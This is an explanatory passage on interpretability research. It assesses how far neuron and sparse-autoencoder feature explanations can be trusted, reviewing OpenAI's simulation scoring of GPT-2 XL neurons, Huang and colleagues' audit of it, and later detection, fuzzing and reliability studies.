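Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors because they were a promising case. Curves are easy to draw and only slightly more complex than edges, which most researchers already agreed networks detect, and the neurons are close enough to the input to trace back through every layer. The aim was to convince sceptics that at least some neurons have a real meaning. Picking the clearest case is sensible for that purpose, but it gives the wrong sample for estimating how often quick verdicts are right, because the interpretation of a neuron that looks clear at first is more likely than average to hold up under closer study.

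The researchers reported that they had understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, and that a glance is usually enough to understand the main function of a neuron family. Olah and colleagues drew on thousands of hours of study when they judged that most neurons, or other directions in a layer, are understandable. This experience is some evidence, but nobody recorded the first impressions and counted how many later proved wrong.

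Neurons in a family are also not independent cases. The ten curve detectors and fifteen high-low frequency detectors are rotated versions of two features, so they are closer to two verdicts than to 25. If 25 independent, randomly chosen verdicts had all proved correct, we could be 95 per cent confident that at least 89 per cent of such verdicts are right. With two, the lower limit is only 22 per cent, and even that doesn't strictly apply here, because these two families were not chosen at random.

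Neither the blinded rating study nor the studies of curve and high-low frequency detectors verified a random sample of quick verdicts in depth. Doing so to the standard of the curve work would take a great deal of work, even for the 30 accepted and 30 rejected neurons in the earlier two-stage example. A less demanding standard may be good enough for image networks. Olah and colleagues consider feature visualisation and dataset examples together strong evidence, since feature visualisation tests causality and dataset examples can reveal a second trigger. Drawing controlled test images is harder to scale up. A few lines of code can draw a curve at any angle, but for a neuron that detects dog heads, Olah and colleagues suggest using a three-dimensional model of a dog.

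## Audits of explanations that had scored well

In an audit, researchers take explanations that passed a quick test and put them through a harder one. This comes closer to showing how often quick verdicts are wrong than months of work on ten curve detectors, which can show only that the explanations of those neurons are right. The main audit used explanations from OpenAI's 2023 project, in which GPT-4 wrote one for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL's feed-forward layers.

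### Scoring an explanation by simulation

OpenAI's method uses GPT-4 as both an explainer and a simulator. The explainer reads a neuron's top examples, with the activation of each token, and writes a short explanation. The simulator reads only that explanation and some further excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the neuron's activations.

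Bau Lab's summary also describes a more demanding test. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL with the simulated activations in place of the neuron's real ones, and compared the resulting change in the model's output with the change caused by replacing the real activations with their average. The test required too much computation to use widely, but they found the correlation to be a reasonable substitute.

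Most explanations scored poorly. The average was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). Even explanations written by people scored low. People who compared explanations tended to prefer the ones with higher scores, so the score reflects something people recognise as quality. GPT-4 was also worse than people at simulating neurons, so some low scores may be due to poor simulation rather than poor explanations.

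About 1,700 neurons, or 0.55 per cent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took such a score to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour at its highest activations. It warned that even these explanations could do very poorly on text unlike the text used to test them.

### Testing 300 of the best explanations

Huang and colleagues audited 300 neurons drawn at random from those 1,700. To look for explanations that were too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that each explanation covered and write a sentence around each one. They then checked whether the neuron fired on those words. To look for explanations that were too narrow, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered it. They also checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95 per cent valid, and removed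 the rest.

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, meaning that about a third of the words that fit an explanation did not activate its neuron. Average recall was 0.50, so the explanations covered half of the test inputs that activated their neurons. The average F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations did contain information about their neurons.

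Some of the errors suggest a better explanation. GPT-4 had explained one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in only one adjective, such as "a negligible impact" and "a drastic impact", and found that the neuron responded about equally to both. It may respond to the size of a change, whether large or small. The "days of the week" neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and failed to fire on some days that did not follow "on".

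Neurons like these may well be interpretable even though GPT-4's explanations of them are wrong. But the researchers found only about six cases involving opposites among 100 explanations that missed some firings. Most of the missed firings formed coherent concepts unrelated to the explanation, which suggests that many of the neurons are polysemantic.

The audit doesn't give a false positive rate for neurons. An average precision of 0.64 could mean that every explanation is right about 64 per cent of the inputs it covers, or that 64 per cent of explanations are perfect and the rest useless. To classify neurons from these results, the researchers would have needed a cut-off for a good explanation and a way to count neurons that have a correct explanation other than the one tested.

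### Was the test too strict?

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. This is a strict standard for recall, because a very weak activation counts as much as the strongest one. For the invented date neuron, the explanation "names of months" has a recall of 0.80 because it misses the invoice dated in figures, where the activation is only 1.4. If we counted only activations above 2 as firing, its recall would be 1.

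The same rule is lenient for precision, since even a faint response to a matching word counts in the explanation's favour. Raising the threshold could only lower precision or leave it unchanged, and for the date neuron precision stays at 0.57. The low threshold may explain some of the shortfall in recall, but not why the neurons failed to respond at all to a third of the words they supposedly detect.

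Recall also depends on how the researchers built the test set. They combined sentences written to fit the explanation with text chosen because the neuron fired on it, so the recall of 0.50 isn't an estimate of the share of firings the explanations would cover in ordinary text.

Vague wording is another problem. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's explanations contain "related to", and others name a general category and then a narrower one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It's unclear whether a question mark should make that neuron fire. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous test sentences, but they still had to decide what each explanation meant. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others.

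The most striking result was that an explanation's F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with its original simulation score. This does not mean that simulation scores are worthless, because the audit included only neurons that scored between 0.8 and 1. Restricting the range of a variable usually weakens its correlation with anything else. If the correlation across all neurons is ρ, and the selected neurons' scores have a standard deviation *u* times that of the full set, the expected correlation among the selected neurons is

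*r* = ρ*u* / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²)

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across all neurons and 0.05 among those above 0.8, so *u* is 0.25. A fairly strong overall correlation of 0.6 would then shrink to 0.18.

With 300 neurons, the 95 per cent confidence interval around −0.1 runs from about −0.21 to 0.01. The whole interval is below the 0.18 in this example, so there is no sign that explanations scoring 0.95 are better than those scoring 0.82. Explanations scoring 0.82 could still be much better than those scoring 0.2, but the audit included no low-scoring neurons for comparison.

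### How a half-wrong explanation can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues explain the gap between the two scores with a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000". GPT-4 generates the explanation that it responds to "2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. All five top excerpts contain "2000", where the simulator correctly predicts a high activation. Wrongly including "2001" in the explanation lowers the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001".

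If a share *s* of all excerpts contains "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is

1 − (1 − *s*)⁵ ≈ 5*s*

When *s* is one in a thousand, this is about 0.5 per cent, so the explanation will get a perfect score 99.5 per cent of the time, even though half of what it covers is wrong. It would take nearly 700 random excerpts to have an even chance of including "2001". In Huang and colleagues' test, about half of the sentences written to fit the explanation would contain "2001", so its precision would be about 0.50.

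### Swapping activations between prompts

The second half of the audit tested whether the model uses each neuron for the concept in its explanation. Huang and colleagues chose common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, that cover about 80,000 of the explanations. For each concept, they swapped activations between prompts for tasks that GPT-2 XL could do perfectly, such as naming a country's capital.

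They did this for groups of neurons ranging from 1 per cent of a layer to all of it. They chose the neurons using GPT-4's explanations and their scores, at random, or by finding those whose activations best distinguished the concept's words from other words in the test prompts. On most tasks, the groups based on GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones. For numbers, they did better than random but much worse than the groups chosen from activations.

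An unchanged answer after swapping one neuron would not have shown that the neuron's explanation was wrong. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron was enough to change the answer, so even a neuron with a perfect explanation would have failed this test. Other neurons may compensate for the change, as happens among those that help Llama choose a word after "an".

The comparison between groups is more informative. The groups chosen from activations did change the model's answers, so the layers contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, and GPT-4's explanations were a poor guide to finding them. This doesn't prove that the explanations misdescribe when the neurons fire, because a neuron that responds to numbers might help the model compare two numbers without helping it convert miles to kilometres. The activation method also had an advantage because it used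 the test prompts themselves to choose neurons.

### Detection, fuzzing and harder counterexamples

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group, proposed two cheaper tests that treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, a language model reads an explanation and several snippets and decides which snippets activate the feature. Fuzzing checks marked tokens instead of whole snippets. EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost $125 by either method, compared with $4,700 for simulation.

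Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) developed these tests further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They argue that when a feature rarely fires, predicting whether it fires on an input matters more than predicting how strongly. Using both tests can also reveal what an explanation lacks. An explanation that identifies the right tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the feature can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

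Both tests include snippets on which the feature doesn't fire, but random snippets seldom reveal that an explanation is too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" will pass because hardly any random snippets contain "stop" in another context. EleutherAI also had a language model write new examples to fit each of 300 explanations. For a significant fraction of the explanations, none of the examples activated the feature.

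A random sample can also miss the feature's triggers. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have a 90 per cent chance of containing neither, and such a sample would not test an explanation that mentioned only Socrates.

Features that resemble the one under test can supply harder counterexamples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each explanation on up to 50 snippets where the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar effect on the model does. For the invented date neuron, a feature that responds to months in general could supply "August is hot here". Researchers can find such counterexamples without guessing what mistake an evaluator has made, which was the difficulty with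 the forced-choice tests. In the same study, two language models write explanations and each tests the other's.

### Can a score be high without the explanation?

An automated score can also mislead because of how a program builds the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website of explanations. The program marked an average of 1.9 tokens in correctly marked snippets and 3.6 in incorrectly marked ones. A rule that only counted the marks, given how many the incorrect snippets had, averaged 97 per cent accuracy across the two kinds of snippet, while the language models that read the explanations averaged 84 per cent.

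That result doesn't mean the language models were counting marks. When Chen gave both kinds of snippet the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, while that of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original models, barely changed. But a score of 84 per cent isn't impressive when a rule with no access to the explanation can do better.

Chen found a similar problem in OpenAI's simulation data. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.16 with the real activations. Predicting the same high value for every token in the five top excerpts, and zero everywhere else, gave 0.23. GPT-4 had no information about which excerpts were the top ones, so it could not have used this shortcut directly. But the comparison shows how much a simulator can raise its score by recognising the right excerpts, even if it can't identify which tokens matter. For example,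 if the top excerpts for a neuron that responds to dates all came from leases, the explanation "legal documents" could get a fair score.

A simple control is to give the scorer another unit's explanation. Jev, a commercial model released in 2026, scored 0.197 on the same 400 neurons with the right explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones. Its predictions therefore depended on the explanations, even though it scored lower on average than the simple rule. Chen concludes that the level of a score is not very informative by itself, but did not find that published rankings of features were wrong.

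*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to doubt rankings of individual features. The study repeatedly scored about 250 sparse autoencoder features from each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. When the scoring used a new random set of examples, this share was close to zero for simulation. For detection, it was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. The ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict.

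Low reliability matters for any audit of top scorers. With a reliability of 0.18, a feature that scores two standard deviations above the average on one draw of excerpts will, on average, score only about 0.36 above it on the next. Some of OpenAI's 1,700 best explanations may have reached 0.8 because their ten excerpts happened to fit them well. How much this affected the scores is unknown, because van der Ben and colleagues studied other models and features, and scores across all GPT-2 XL neurons may vary more widely, which would make them more reliable.

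Rewording an explanation made little difference to its detection score, with a reliability of 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other. Fuzzing scores were much less reliable, at 0.24 and 0.27. A score that depends this much on wording is a poor basis for calling one feature interpretable and another not. Changing the text collection also altered the scores, but some of that change could reflect real differences in how a feature behaves, since it may respond differently to computer code and encyclopedia articles.

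### When the label or the judge is wrong

Automated judges can also reject good explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe sparse autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B, using existing Neuronpedia labels as the correct answers. GPT-4.1-mini then scored how closely each new description matched the existing label. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero.

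| Main reason for the zero | Share of the 100 |
|---|---|
| The existing label was ambiguous or wrong | 43.5% |
| The new description was wrong | about 27% |
| The feature fired too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| The judge overlooked a match | 11% |

One feature fires on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its existing label mentions technical terms about computation. The new description correctly identifies comparisons and contrasts, but it scored zero. Counting this zero as a failure of interpretability would be a false negative.

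These percentages apply only to cases where the label and the new description disagreed completely, so they don't mean that 43.5 per cent of all Neuronpedia labels are bad. Li and colleagues also compared the judge with one person on 100 pairs of descriptions. Their verdicts matched in 64 cases and were opposite in only three. In the other 33, one verdict was a tie and the other favoured one description.

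A low score can thus come from the feature, the explainer or the judge. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to help researchers separate these causes. Three language models explain each feature, and the tool shows where their explanations and three different scores agree. A person then reads the examples and decides whether the explanations missed a pattern in spelling or context, or whether the feature has no coherent pattern. A classifier extends these decisions to similar features. Three experts used the tool on a set of 16,384 features. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the explainers may agree because they share a bias.

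### Do people make the same mistakes?

All these audits tested machine-generated explanations and verdicts, so they are evidence about human judgements only by analogy. The analogy is stronger for errors caused by the examples than for errors caused by the rater.

Using a model removes some sources of human error, such as fatigue. The model applies the same instructions to every neuron, so a study with one model avoids the twofold difference between raters that appeared in the SoLU ratings. It also writes down every explanation, which the SoLU raters did not, so researchers can test the explanations on new text.

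A machine that sees only a feature's top-activating examples has the same gaps in its evidence as a person who sees only those examples, and a narrow text collection will mislead it too. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based only on top examples were often concise and specific but failed to cover the feature's other activations. Explanations based on examples from the whole activation range covered more but were sometimes too broad. A person working from the same examples would face the same tradeoff between specificity and coverage.

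An EleutherAI researcher explained 35 features by hand, and the explanations were similar to those from language models. This suggests that people and language models make some of the same mistakes, but a sample of one person and 35 features is too small to show how often.

The explanations that Huang and colleagues audited had also passed a much more selective test than a quick look. Only 0.55 per cent of GPT-2 XL neurons reached a simulation score of 0.8, whereas the SoLU raters accepted about 35 per cent of neurons from ordinary models. If explanations from that top half a per cent have a recall of only 0.50, the themes behind the raters' positive verdicts are unlikely to do much better across a neuron's full range. However, GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did in 2023, so a person might have found simple explanations for many of the GPT-2 XL neurons that scored below 0.8.
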